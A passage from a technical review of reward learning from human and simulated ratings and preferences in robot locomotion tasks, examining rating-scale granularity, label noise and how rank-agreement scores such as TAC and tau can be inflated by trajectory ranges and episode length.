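RbRL's constant k may account for part of the conflict, because its effect depends on the number of classes. With n classes of equal width, RbRL's formula makes the correct class exp(k/n²) times as probable as a neighbouring one for a clip in the middle of its range. At k = 30, this factor is about 1,800 with two classes and 2.3 with six, where a clip in the middle of an inner class gets a probability of 0.52 for its own class. Wu and colleagues kept k at 30 for every number of classes in their multi-task experiments, so adding classes there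 also made the loss much less sharp.

Kharyal and colleagues varied the number of rating classes on Reacher, the robot-arm task. R4 performed consistently across class counts, while RbRL's results depended strongly on them. This fits the idea that RbRL's loss causes much of this sensitivity, but one arm task is weak evidence about locomotion.

Only one locomotion experiment, by White and colleagues, varied the number of classes with a human rater. One of the researchers rated Cheetah clips on scales of two to eight classes, with three runs per scale. Scales with three to seven classes led to better policies than those with two or eight. White and colleagues conclude that very fine scales make ratings inaccurate. That is plausible, but the same person rated the clips for all 21 runs, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison.

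AI raters showed a similar limit with even fewer classes. Luu and colleagues asked a vision-language model to rate robot-arm behaviour on scales of two, three and four classes. Two classes worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, where success is clear-cut, and three worked best for opening a drawer, which can be partly open. Four classes did worse on both tasks, which Luu and colleagues attribute to more ambiguous and inconsistent ratings.

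### Why finer scales add both information and error

Raters tend to mislabel more clips when there are more classes, because more clips fall near a boundary. If cheetah speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 10 metres per second, and a rater's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second, the rater mislabels about 4% of clips with two equal classes and about 35% with ten.

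A finer rating scale can improve the ranking even if more clips are mislabelled, as long as the rater judges speed equally accurately on both scales and the loss function tolerates small errors. The two-class ratings put just under 50% of all pairs in the right order and about 0.3% in the wrong one, leaving the rest tied. If the rater instead wrote down each estimated speed, about 95% of pairs would be in the right order and 5% in the wrong one. Correct pairs minus wrong pairs, as a share of all pairs, would rise from 0.50 to 0.89.

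A simulated driving task in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) supports the same conclusion. The paper compared judgements of how strongly a rater prefers one option with judgements that allow only a preference or a tie. Under the same noise model, the finer judgements led to better learned rewards. With one method of choosing questions, the alignment score after 20 rounds was 0.86 for the finer judgements and 0.77 for the coarser ones.

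These calculations ignore the possibility that people rate less consistently on finer scales. Research on questionnaires gives a rough idea of where adding categories stops helping. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (2000), Preston and Colman asked 149 people to rate shops or restaurants on scales of 2 to 11 points and on a 101-point scale. Scales with two, three or four points performed relatively poorly on several measures of reliability and validity, and results improved up to about seven points. In *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales* (2008), Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz recommend four to seven categories, based on simulated answers, and warn against offering more than people can tell apart. These results resemble the Cheetah expert's range of three to seven, but rating a restaurant from memory is very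 different from judging a two-second clip of a robot.

Wu, White and colleagues suggest basing class boundaries on the smallest difference that people can notice. Another option is to help raters stay consistent. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes an interface that shows each new example beside four previously scored ones, two with the closest predicted returns and two with the most similar movements. Users can revise the old scores. About 300 scores were enough to train a good policy for pressing a button with a robot arm. The interface makes rating more like comparing, so it probably loses some of the speed advantage of ratings.

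### Changing the classes during training

R4 merges its narrow early rating classes into broader ones as the agent improves, because a scale that suits an untrained agent soon fits poorly. It also adds a class when a clip's return falls outside the existing range. Kharyal and colleagues compare this to how people adjust their standards with experience.

The Cheetah-run thresholds show the benefit of starting with a fine scale. Suppose early clips have returns spread evenly between 0 and 60 on the scale of a full episode. The early thresholds divide this range into seven classes, which fix the order of about 85% of pairs. The later thresholds divide it into two classes, which fix about 50%. Ten classes of 100 points each would fix none, because every clip would fall in the lowest class.

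The thresholds also depend on the task. For Walker-stand, the early classes between 130 and 170 are only 10 points wide, presumably because an untrained walker often scores in that range.

The order lost in merging matters less for training once the agent stops producing such poor clips. An experimenter could keep this order by recording it for each old pair before merging and then training on pairs instead of classes.

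Kharyal and colleagues report no comparison between changing and fixed classes on the same task, so it is unclear how much the changing classes contribute to R4's results. For Humanoid-stand they list a single set of 14 classes, so merging may not have been necessary there. They also used the scheme only with simulated raters, whose standards change exactly when programmed to. A person who starts using a broader "bad" class may also change what the other classes mean, and R4 would then treat old and new ratings as equivalent when they are not.

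## Measured agreement in locomotion experiments

Ratings determine only part of the order, so researchers have to measure how closely a trained reward model agrees with the environment. Kharyal and colleagues used TAC to score R4, RbRL and three methods that learn from preferences. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) correlated learned rewards with built-in ones on six MuJoCo robots. Adikari and colleagues scored models trained on preferences at several levels, from single steps to whole trajectories.

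In all three cases, a program produced the labels from the hidden reward. The scores therefore measure how well a model recovers a reward from consistent labels, and they don't apply to models trained on human ratings.

| Study | Simulated labels | Measure | Data for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharyal and colleagues | Ratings for two methods, preferences for three | TAC | Trajectories from the agents' training |
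| Metz and colleagues | Ratings, preferences and four other kinds | A correlation of unnamed type | A separate validation set |
| Adikari and colleagues | Preferences from two programs with different goals | Spearman, Pearson, tau-b and TAC | Runs of trained policies |

### TAC scores for R4 and other methods

The TAC scores come from experiments in which ratings arrived while the agent was learning. Kharyal and colleagues gave every method the same number of labels. R4 and RbRL received ratings, while three other methods received preferences:

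- **PEBBLE** lets the agent explore without a reward before it asks for any preferences.
- **SURF** also trains on unlabelled pairs and on altered copies of clips.
- **QPA** requests preferences for clips that are close to the agent's current behaviour.

| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
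| Humanoid-stand | 0.63 | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

If ties are rare, the Walker-walk scores mean that R4's model ordered about 86% of trajectory pairs correctly and RbRL's about 63%. On the other two tasks, RbRL's accuracy was 51% and 49%, no better than guessing.

R4 scored much higher than RbRL on all three tasks, but its loss function may not be the only reason. R4 also collected more ratings early in training, selected clips differently and changed its rating classes as training progressed. Kharyal and colleagues ran RbRL in its default configuration. If that included evenly spaced classes, most early clips would have received the lowest rating, leaving RbRL with few ordered pairs to learn from.

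The choice of tasks may also exaggerate the gap. The researchers trained agents on six tasks but reported TAC scores for only three. The other three include Quadruped-walk and Quadruped-run, where agents trained with RbRL achieved about the same returns as those trained with R4, so RbRL's reward models may have agreed better with the environment on those two tasks.

### Why preferences did better on Cheetah-run

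All three preference methods showed higher agreement than R4 on Cheetah-run. PEBBLE's model misordered about 6% of the pairs and R4's about 20%, although R4's agents earned higher returns. In the main text, Kharyal and colleagues describe R4's rewards as generally better aligned than those of the other methods, but their scores support this on only two of the three tasks.

The result is surprising because a set of ratings orders far more pairs of clips than the same number of preferences does. But a simulated preference can separate two clips with similar returns that a simulated rater would put in the same class.

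This limit could matter a lot for an agent that learns quickly. The later rating scheme for Cheetah-run puts all returns between 600 and 800 in one class. Suppose 60% of R4's trajectories fell in that range and the rest were spread evenly below it. The classes would then determine the order of only 62% of the pairs. A model that ordered the classes correctly and the clips within them at random would score about 0.62, close to R4's actual 0.60.

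The example assumes that the classes for clips also apply to whole trajectories, and the real distribution of returns may be different. R4 also used nearly the same classes on Walker-walk, where it scored higher than the preference methods. Coarse ratings may therefore explain the Cheetah-run result, but the published scores are not enough to confirm this.

### The trajectories behind the TAC scores

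The main weakness of these scores is the choice of trajectories. Kharyal and colleagues computed TAC on trajectories "encountered during training", and each method trained its own agent. They do not mention using a common set of trajectories. If each model was scored on its own agent's behaviour, some models had trajectories that were much easier to rank than others.

The difference could be large. In Humanoid-stand, R4's agents averaged an environment return of 537 out of a possible 1,000 by the end of training, while PEBBLE's averaged 30 and those of the other three methods, including RbRL, averaged between 4 and 6. R4's trajectories would thus include failed attempts and long periods of standing, which are easy to tell apart, while RbRL's would be almost all failures with nearly equal returns.

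If a reward model's learned return equaled the environment return plus a random error with a standard deviation of 50 points, its tau would be about 0.83 on trajectories with returns spread evenly from 0 to 600, but about 0.04 on trajectories with returns from 0 to 10. Two equally accurate models could therefore show a gap like the one between R4 and RbRL on Humanoid-stand if their test trajectories covered different ranges of returns.

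The low scores still provide some information about the models. A poor reward model can keep an agent failing, so a narrow range of returns may itself result from poor agreement. But a score computed only from failures cannot show whether the model would rank a standing robot above a fallen one, the most important comparison for this task.

On Cheetah-run, the same weakness may have put R4 at a disadvantage. If R4's agents spent much of their training near their final average return of 748, many of their trajectories would have had similar returns. The preference methods' agents had final average returns between 464 and 502, with more variation, so their trajectories may have been easier to order.

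Kharyal and colleagues also leave out several details that affect how far readers can trust the scores:

- **Variation between runs.** The scores are averages with no measure of spread. RbRL's average of 0.02 on Cheetah-run could mean that every run scored near zero, or that one scored 0.90 and four scored −0.20. The second kind of pattern is plausible, because the agents' returns had a mean of 111 and a standard deviation of 210. One successful run and four failures would give similar figures.
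- **The number of trajectories.** A million training steps contain 1,000 full episodes, but the scores may come from a smaller sample.
- **The version of the reward model.** The model changes throughout training. Ranking all trajectories with the final model tests that model, whereas using the learned returns recorded at the time would mix scores from different versions with different units.
- **The discount factor.** The agents trained with a factor of 0.99, but the researchers' scatter plots of learned against environment returns use plain sums, so a plot and a TAC score for the same model may not match.

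The trajectories also overlap with the training data, because the rated clips came from them. The scores therefore mix agreement on labelled and unlabelled behaviour.

A fairer comparison would pool trajectories from all five methods and have every final reward model rank the same pool. The experiments with fixed datasets would be even better for this test, because R4 and RbRL learned from the same labelled trajectories and differed mainly in their loss. For those experiments, Kharyal and colleagues report only the trained agents' returns.

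### Ratings compared with other feedback

Metz and colleagues avoided much of this problem by creating fixed datasets of labelled behaviour and scoring the resulting reward models on a separate validation set. They also correlated the learned rewards with one another, which is possible only if the models score the same data. Their six robots were HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Swimmer, Ant, Hopper and Humanoid.

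For each robot, they trained expert agents and saved copies at 20 points during training. These copies produced behaviour ranging from clumsy to skilled, which the researchers cut into 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps. They repeated the process to obtain five datasets. A program then generated six kinds of feedback from the built-in reward or from the experts:

| Feedback | What the program supplied | What the model learned from it |
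|---|---|---|
| Ratings | A number from 1 to 10 for each clip | The clip's learned return should equal the number |
| Preferences | The better of two clips | The better clip should have the higher learned return |
| Demonstrations | A clip from an expert | The expert's clip should beat random behaviour |
| Corrections | An expert's clip from the same starting state as an ordinary clip | The expert's clip should beat the ordinary one |
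| Descriptions | The average built-in reward of a group of similar steps | The typical step in the group should have that reward |
| Descriptive preferences | The better of two such groups | The better group's typical step should have the higher reward |

To simulate ratings, the program divided the range of clip returns into ten bins of equal width. If returns ran from 0 to 200, each rating would cover 20 points, so a clip with a return of 39 would get a rating of 2 and a clip with a return of 41 would get a rating of 3. The reward model then minimised the squared difference between its learned return and the rating.

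This method treats ratings as numbers rather than ranks, which suits these simulated ratings unusually well. The bins have equal width, so each rating is a rounded version of the return. If returns are spread evenly over the ten bins, the Pearson correlation between rating and return is 0.995. Human ratings aren't spaced this regularly, so the method could do worse with them even if people ordered every clip correctly.

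The program rated clips by discounted return, while the model's learned return was an undiscounted sum. The discount factors for the MuJoCo robots ranged from 0.98 to 0.9999. At 0.98, the last step of a 50-step clip counts for 37% as much as the first, so two clips with the same undiscounted sum could get different ratings.

### Correlations on six robots

Metz and colleagues found that learned rewards correlated highly with the built-in reward on the MuJoCo robots for most kinds of feedback, including ratings and preferences. Correlations were lower for demonstrations and corrections. The researchers attribute this to the labels coming from an expert's behaviour rather than directly from the reward.

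A more specific explanation is that the label types order different pairs of clips. A demonstration places an expert above random behaviour, like a rating scale with only the two extreme classes. The loss would be just as low if the model ranked a slow walk above a fast one, as long as it ranked the expert highest. A correction compares an ordinary clip with an expert's, but never with another ordinary clip. Ratings and preferences order ordinary clips directly, and the validation data probably contained many of them.

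Agreement also varied by robot. On Humanoid it was lower than on the other MuJoCo robots, while on Ant the learned rewards closely followed the built-in reward over sequences of 100 steps. (High correlation did not reliably lead to better agents.)

These correlations are difficult to compare with R4's TAC scores because Metz and colleagues do not name the correlation coefficient or state whether they calculated it over steps or clips. They describe it as a correlation between reward functions, which suggests they calculated it over single steps rather than whole trajectories.

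A comparison over single steps would also favour descriptions. Descriptions give the average hidden reward for each of 10,000 groups of similar steps, so the model has little to infer. A rating gives one number for 50 steps, and the model has to infer which steps produced it. A high correlation for ratings is therefore more informative, although 10,000 ratings are far more than a person would normally provide.

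### What noise did to the correlations

Metz and colleagues then added errors to the labels. For ratings, they replaced each number with a random one drawn from a bell curve centred on the original rating and cut off at 1 and 10. The standard deviation was a noise level multiplied by the width of the scale, or about 5 points at a noise level of 0.5.

With noise that severe, a clip that deserved a 1 would receive 4.4 on average, and one that deserved a 10 would receive 6.6. The worst clip would get a higher rating than the best about 26% of the time. For preferences, the researchers added noise to the returns and recorded which clip then had the higher return. At low levels, this noise mostly reverses pairs of similar clips, as they intended. At a level of 0.5, it would also reverse about a quarter of the pairs with the largest possible difference.

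More noise generally lowered the correlation with the built-in reward. The correlation fell more for ratings and preferences than for descriptions on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the researchers saw similar effects on the other robots. For demonstrations, the correlation started lower and changed less.

The change for demonstrations was small because noise altered the states and actions in the expert's clip but never reversed the label that placed the clip above random behaviour. This stability reflects how the experiment introduced errors, and a person who demonstrated the task badly could do more damage.

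The decline for ratings is more informative, because better clips still receive higher ratings on average, even at the highest noise level. The correlation fell even with 10,000 clips per dataset, so having the average ratings in the right order may not be enough for a study with only 100 ratings, at least with a squared-error loss and errors this large.

These results do not show how R4 or RbRL would respond. The noise test by Kharyal and colleagues used smaller errors and measured the agents' returns rather than agreement. Metz and colleagues note that their method may underestimate human error, because people misclick and misunderstand instructions. They recommend fitting the noise to measurements of real raters.

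### Agreement at several levels

Adikari and colleagues provide the most detailed scores, for models trained on simulated preferences. Their method, LEMUR, learns a separate reward model for each rater, and in the main experiments the raters were two programs. On a version of Cheetah, one program favoured speed and the other favoured low effort. On a version of Hopper, one program gave a weight of 0.8 to forward speed, 0.1 to jump height and 0.1 to energy use, while the other used weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

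Each score measures agreement between a learned reward and the weighted reward of the program that supplied its labels, averaged over the two programs. The scores therefore don't measure agreement with the standard environment return for either robot. The labels were also plentiful, with each program supplying 3,900 preferences on Cheetah by default.

The researchers compared LEMUR with two other methods. Their adaptation of PbMORL trains one model on the pooled labels of both programs. FPbRL learns a combined reward that gives extra weight to whichever rater is worse off.

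| Robot | Level and measure | LEMUR | PbMORL | FPbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Single steps, Spearman | 0.710 | 0.701 | 0.512 |
| Cheetah | Single steps, Pearson | 0.863 | 0.870 | 0.493 |
| Cheetah | Steps within a trajectory | 0.858 | 0.866 | 0.494 |
| Cheetah | Trajectories, tau-b | 0.939 | 0.945 | 0.567 |
| Cheetah | Trajectories, TAC | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.633 |
| Hopper | Single steps, Spearman | 0.945 | 0.512 | 0.648 |
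| Hopper | Single steps, Pearson | 0.951 | 0.518 | 0.716 |
| Hopper | Steps within a trajectory | 0.947 | 0.585 | 0.714 |
| Hopper | Trajectories, tau-b | 0.914 | 0.347 | 0.933 |
| Hopper | Trajectories, TAC | 0.856 | 0.343 | 0.933 |

On Hopper, LEMUR's agreement seems to decline slightly from single steps to trajectories, from 0.945 to 0.914. But the first number is a Spearman correlation and the second a tau-b. If the two sets of rewards follow a joint normal distribution, the conversion is

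tau = (2/π) × arcsin(2 × sin(π × Spearman / 6))

LEMUR's step-level Spearman correlation of 0.945 on Hopper then corresponds to a tau of about 0.80, so its agreement was closer for trajectories than for steps. The difference was larger on Cheetah, where the step-level correlation of 0.710 corresponds to a tau of 0.52, compared with 0.939 for trajectories.

Errors that cancel out would explain this. If a model's errors on single steps are independent, their sum grows only about 32-fold over 1,000 steps, while a steady difference between two policies grows 1,000-fold. A model can therefore misjudge many individual steps and still rank whole trajectories well. PbMORL on Hopper did not show this benefit. Its step correlation of 0.512 corresponds to a tau of 0.36, and its trajectory score was 0.347. Its errors probably had a consistent direction, so summing more steps did not remove them.

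Pooling the labels is a likely source of such errors. On Cheetah, the two programs weighted the rewards 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.6, and the pooled model agreed with them as well as LEMUR's separate models did. The two Hopper programs differed more, and the pooled model's TAC was 0.343, compared with 0.856 for the separate models. These scores correspond to pairwise accuracies of about 67% and 93%. The same problem could affect a model trained on several people's combined ratings if some value speed and others a steady gait.

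### How firm the trajectory scores are

Adikari and colleagues had only six LEMUR policies to run, so the scores for trajectories have a narrower basis than those for single steps. The policies represent different compromises between speed and effort, and their behaviour varies less than an agent's does between its first stumbles and its final gait. The researchers do not specify whether all three methods ranked the same trajectories, so their comparison may have the same weakness as the R4 scores.

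LEMUR's tau-b on Hopper was 0.914, with a standard deviation of 0.002 between runs. That spread is too small for each method to have ranked six trajectories once per training run, because the average for the two programs could then change only in steps of 0.067. The researchers probably averaged over repeated runs of the same policies, which reduces random variation but does not add new kinds of behaviour.

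FPbRL's two scores of 0.933 on Hopper have a reported standard deviation of zero. One wrong pair out of 15 for one program and none for the other would give exactly this average. Independently trained models would be very unlikely to make the same error in every run, so FPbRL's lead over LEMUR at this level is weak evidence. Adikari and colleagues interpret this lead as a sign that FPbRL orders whole behaviours consistently despite rewarding individual steps poorly, and they recommend reporting both levels.

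LEMUR's TAC of 0.898 on Cheetah is close to PEBBLE's 0.883 on Cheetah-run. Both methods learned from simulated preferences, and their results suggest that a cheetah's reward is fairly easy to recover from such labels. The scores are not otherwise comparable, since the hidden rewards, trajectories and numbers of labels all differed. High scores on running robots may not extend to other tasks. LEMUR's TAC was only 0.347 when a robot arm had to close a drawer.

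### Scores for human labels

Kharyal and colleagues and Adikari and colleagues also trained reward models on human labels, but neither study gives an agreement score for them.

The public Hopper data from Kharyal and colleagues could provide a first estimate of rank agreement for reward models learned from human ratings. Training used only 100 of each participant's 115 ratings, so an analyst could compute tau between the learned and environment returns of the remaining clips, about 15 per participant.

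Fifteen clips form 105 pairs, which is enough for only a rough answer. If the learned and environment returns were unrelated, tau would still vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.19. Averaging over six participants would reduce this to about 0.08 if their results were independent, so the test could distinguish strong agreement from none. Distinguishing R4 from a slightly better or worse method would require more clips, which an analyst could get by retraining the models several times and leaving out a different set of ratings each time.

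## How agreement depends on the trajectories compared

A reward model's rank agreement with environment returns depends partly on which trajectories the experimenter compares, so high agreement on one set may not carry over to another. The third step of the argument, that the order holds for trajectories nobody rated, therefore needs to specify which unrated trajectories it covers.

### The range of returns

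In the six-clip example, tau is 0.60 overall but −0.33 among the three best clips, because the model ranks D above both E and F. Most of the overall score comes from the nine pairs that match a good clip with a poor one, all of which the model orders correctly. An agent that has already learned to move well produces clips like D, E and F, which the model orders worse than chance. If the agent repeated D, the clip the model ranks highest, it would earn a return of 600, compared with 900 for F.

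Larger samples can hide the same problem. Suppose an experimenter collects 100 trajectories each of a robot falling, walking and running, with environment returns of 0 to 200, 400 to 600 and 800 to 1,000. A reward model ranks the three kinds of behaviour correctly but orders the trajectories within each kind at random. Its expected tau is 0.67, because two thirds of all pairs combine different kinds. Its Spearman correlation is about 0.89 and, if its learned returns have the same spread as the environment's, its Pearson correlation is about 0.97. On the running trajectories alone, all three measures would be near zero.

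Experimenters often produce such mixtures unintentionally, for example by saving copies of an agent throughout its training, as Metz and colleagues did. But at any moment, the agent itself chooses only among slightly different versions of its current behavior.

For Pearson's correlation the effect has a simple formula. If the learned return, after rescaling, equals the environment return plus an independent error,

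Pearson = s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the environment returns and e that of the error. With an error of 100 points, the correlation is 0.95 when the returns have a standard deviation of 300 and 0.45 when they have one of 50. A paper that reports s along with the correlation lets readers work out e, which is easier to compare between studies.

Experimenters can also compute tau separately for the lowest, middle and highest thirds of the returns, but this requires a large sample. With 33 trajectories in a third, the tau of a model that ranks them at random has a standard deviation of 0.12, so a value of 0.2 is only weak evidence that a model does better than chance.

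A low tau among the best trajectories does not always matter. If their returns all lie between 740 and 760, choosing the wrong one lowers the return by at most 20 points. Comparing the environment return of the trajectory the model ranks highest with that of the best one available shows whether the errors lose much return.

### Episode length in Hopper

Hopper's reward adds a second source of inflated scores. With the bonus for healthy steps, an episode's return is roughly its number of steps multiplied by one plus the average speed. Now take a reward model that has learned nothing about hopping and gives every step a reward of 1. Its learned return is the length of the episode:

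| Episode | Steps before the end (learned return) | Average speed (metres per second) | Environment return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 75 |
| 2 | 120 | 1.5 | 300 |
| 3 | 300 | 1.0 | 600 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.0 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 400 | 2.0 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 2,500 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 3,500 |

The model, which ranks episodes only by their duration, orders 17 of the 21 pairs correctly, ties three, and misorders one (episodes 4 and 5), giving a tau-b of 0.82. A model that gave each step exactly the robot's forward speed, but no bonus for staying healthy, would misorder three pairs and have a lower tau-b of 0.71.

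Any agreement score for Hopper should therefore be reported with a baseline: the tau-b between episode length and environment return on the same trajectories. If episode length alone scores 0.82 and the reward model scores 0.85, the model adds little beyond episode length. A second score should cover only pairs of episodes with equal length. In the table, these are the three pairs among episodes 4, 6 and 7, which the constant reward ties and the speed-only reward orders correctly.

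The Gym versions of Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid also end an episode when the robot leaves its healthy range, so they need the same baseline. Episodes in HalfCheetah and the Control Suite tasks have a fixed length, so duration cannot explain a high score there. This applies to all of R4's TAC scores, which come from Control Suite tasks.

Few researchers have run a control of this kind. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) came closest in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, which introduced a reward-learning method called D-REX. In their Atari experiments, they passed the learned reward through a function that outputs only values between 0 and 1, so each extra step added to the total. To check that D-REX did more than reward survival, they also trained agents on a constant reward of 1 per step in seven games. D-REX led to higher scores in six. In Enduro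 and Seaquest, where a player can prolong the game by doing nothing, agents trained on the constant reward scored 0 and 1 respectively. But they beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, and beat D-REX in Pong.

Brown and colleagues did not run this control on their two locomotion tasks, Hopper and HalfCheetah. They did see the length effect in some of their Atari reward models, which gave a small positive reward for staying alive, and the agent sometimes sat at the start screen collecting it. They prevented this by adding examples of a player doing nothing and ranking them last.

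Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) reported another case in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, an earlier paper on a related method, T-REX. Their model for Pong gave higher rewards to long games that neither side clearly won.

### From short clips to whole episodes

Raters usually see clips of 50 to 200 steps, while an episode can last 1,000. Even a model that orders every clip correctly can misorder episodes.

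Ratings of equal-length clips don't determine the constant added to the reward at each step. This matters on Hopper, where an episode ends when the robot falls. Suppose the learned reward is speed minus 1 and the true reward is speed plus 1. The two rank equal-length clips identically. Over whole episodes, a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps has a learned return of −1,000 and an environment return of 1,000, while one that falls after 10 steps without moving has returns of −10 and 10. The learned reward therefore ranks these two episodes in the wrong order.

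Clips of different lengths help determine the constant. In the Hopper study by Kharyal and colleagues, a model with a strongly negative constant would have given too high a rank to the short clips that ended in a fall, so training would have corrected it. But the clips were at most 200 steps long, and the same constant has to apply to episodes five times as long.

A clip may also miss what happens later. For example, a cheetah robot might run at 5 metres per second for 300 steps, then flip onto its back and stop. Ignoring control penalties, it would earn 1,500 in a full 1,000-step episode, while a robot that jogs at 2 metres per second throughout would earn 2,000. In a clip of the first 200 steps, however, the faster robot earns 1,000 and the slower one 400, so a rater would be right to prefer the faster robot's clip. Unless another clip shows a robot on its back, the ratings won't train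 the model to assign that position a low reward, and the model may also rank the faster robot's full episode higher.

Small sets of clips leave many such gaps. One hundred clips of at most 200 steps each contain no more than 20,000 steps, or 20 full episodes, whereas an agent may train for a million steps.

Discounting has little effect on the order of short clips but can reverse the order of full episodes. For example, suppose a cheetah runs steadily at 4 metres per second in one 1,000-step episode, and in another it takes 200 steps to get up and then runs at 6. If the reward at each step equals the speed, the plain returns are 4,000 and 4,800, so the second episode ranks higher. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are about 400 and 80, so the first ranks higher. An experimenter who compared a reward model's discounted returns with plain environment returns would therefore find this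 pair in the wrong order even if the model reproduced the environment's reward exactly.

In T-REX, Brown and colleagues fit the reward model using undiscounted sums of predicted rewards over short clips, but define a policy's performance by its discounted return.

Independent errors on single steps tend to cancel over a long episode, as LEMUR's scores suggested, but errors from a wrong constant or a misjudged posture accumulate.

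### Extrapolation in T-REX and D-REX

Two papers from 2019 directly tested whether a learned ranking holds for behaviour better than any in the training data. Both methods learned from rankings of whole trajectories rather than ratings of clips, and no human supplied the rankings for the locomotion tasks. Few later papers have tested extrapolation as explicitly.

Brown and colleagues applied Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX) to HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. For each task, they briefly trained an agent on the built-in reward, saved a copy after every five updates and recorded a 1,000-step trajectory from each copy. In the hardest setting, they kept only the worst nine trajectories for HalfCheetah and Hopper and the worst 12 for Ant, and ranked them by environment return. They then cut 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips from these trajectories and trained a network to assign a higher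 learned return to the clip from the higher-ranked trajectory.

Each clip thus takes the rank of its whole trajectory, the reverse of what happens with clip ratings. A stumble from a good run counts as better than the best moment of a poor run. Labeling clips this way adds noise, but it turns a handful of trajectories into thousands of training pairs.

The paper then plots learned returns against environment returns for a set of trajectories that includes some far better than any in the training set. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the learned returns kept rising with the environment returns well past the best demonstration. On Ant, the correlation was weaker. The paper gives no correlation coefficients for these plots.

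The distances covered suggest a reason for the difference:

| Robot | Best training trajectory (metres) | Agent trained on the built-in reward (metres) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 12.5 | 199.1 | 6% |
| Hopper | 3.7 | 15.9 | 23% |
| Ant | 1.6 | 182.2 | 1% |

The worst 12 Ant trajectories contained almost no forward movement. A model trained on them can learn which ways of standing and twitching went with slightly higher returns, but it has hardly any examples showing that moving forward is good. HalfCheetah's trajectories were also poor, but the best of them showed the robot crawling forward.

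Brown and colleagues connect the weak correlation on Ant to a failed policy. With 40 trajectories, the best of which covered 54.6 metres, the T-REX agent covered only 7.3 metres. However, the published plot is for a different reward model, trained on the worst 12 trajectories. The agent trained on that model did better than its best demonstration, covering 4.9 metres compared with 1.6.

D-REX removes the need for a ranking. It trains a neural network to copy a demonstrator's behaviour, then replaces some of the network's actions with random ones, on the assumption that more of this noise makes a trajectory worse. The Hopper and HalfCheetah experiments used 20 noise levels with five trajectories at each, and treated trajectories from the same level as equal.

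These labels resemble ratings with 20 classes of five trajectories each, which would order 96% of the pairs. But Brown and colleagues discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, because such pairs made training unstable. That leaves about 53% of all pairs, close to the share that two equal rating classes would order. The discarded pairs are the ones most likely to have similar returns.

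The test trajectories came from agents that had trained longer on the built-in reward than the demonstrator had. The paper describes the correlation between learned and environment returns as relatively strong across most tasks but gives no coefficients. Its locomotion plots cover Hopper and HalfCheetah but not Ant.

Both tests are limited because the better trajectories came from agents that were maximising the built-in reward, so they look like competent running. An agent that maximises the learned reward may behave quite differently, including by making movements that exploit misleading features.

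### Coefficients from later papers

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, measured D-REX again and got a much less even picture. They also varied where the training trajectories came from. One source was D-REX's own, a network that copies the demonstrator. The others were AIRL, a method that learns a reward and a policy together from demonstrations, and Noisy-AIRL, their version that adds noise during this learning. In all three cases they made trajectories of different quality by adding noise to the resulting policy. The correlations for D-REX's loss were:

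| Source of training trajectories | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied demonstrator | 0.845 | −0.023 | 0.621 |
| AIRL | 0.895 | 0.797 | 0.335 |
| Noisy-AIRL | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.199 |

With the loss unchanged, a new source of training trajectories raises the correlation on Hopper from about zero to 0.88 but cuts it by two thirds on Ant. (The paper's introduction gives 0.797 as the result of prior work on Hopper, but that figure comes from D-REX's loss with AIRL trajectories. The original method scored −0.023.) Chen and colleagues argue that copying the demonstrator produces a reward model that fails on unfamiliar states. The comparison doesn't test this cleanly, because they computed the correlations on training and test trajectories together, so changing the training data also changed part of the data used to score the model.

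Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR) estimates a curve of performance against noise and trains the learned return to match it, so it does not assume that each increase in noise lowers performance by the same amount. With Noisy-AIRL trajectories, its agreement with environment returns was 0.941 on HalfCheetah, 0.940 on Hopper and 0.970 on Ant.

Part of SSRR's advantage over D-REX may come from how it spaces trajectories rather than how it orders them. Chen and colleagues prove that, for trajectories at any three noise levels, D-REX's loss places the middle one halfway between the others. If the measure is Pearson's correlation, it penalises this spacing even when the order is right. They also report ranking accuracy, which ignores spacing. It was 87.5% for SSRR and 79.4% for D-REX on HalfCheetah, 85.4% and 80.2% on Hopper, and 88.0% and 68.1% on Ant.

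Without ties, an accuracy of 87.5% corresponds to a tau of 0.75. If this accuracy and the correlation of 0.941 describe the same SSRR model, the model put one pair in eight in the wrong order despite its high correlation.

*Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023) builds on D-REX's noisy trajectories. The method uses the difference between two trajectories' noise levels to measure how far apart they should be, and trains the network to represent similar trajectories similarly. It also scores states in short sequences, each five states long on the locomotion tasks, instead of one by one.

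They tested on 100 new episodes, most of them better than anything in the training data, but calculated the correlation on these and the training trajectories combined. The table compares their values with those from the earlier paper, whose SSRR values are for the Noisy-AIRL version.

| Method | HalfCheetah, Chen and colleagues | HalfCheetah, Li and colleagues | Hopper, Chen and colleagues | Hopper, Li and colleagues |
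|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-REX | 0.845 | 0.900 | −0.023 | 0.412 |
| SSRR | 0.941 | 0.986 | 0.940 | 0.822 |
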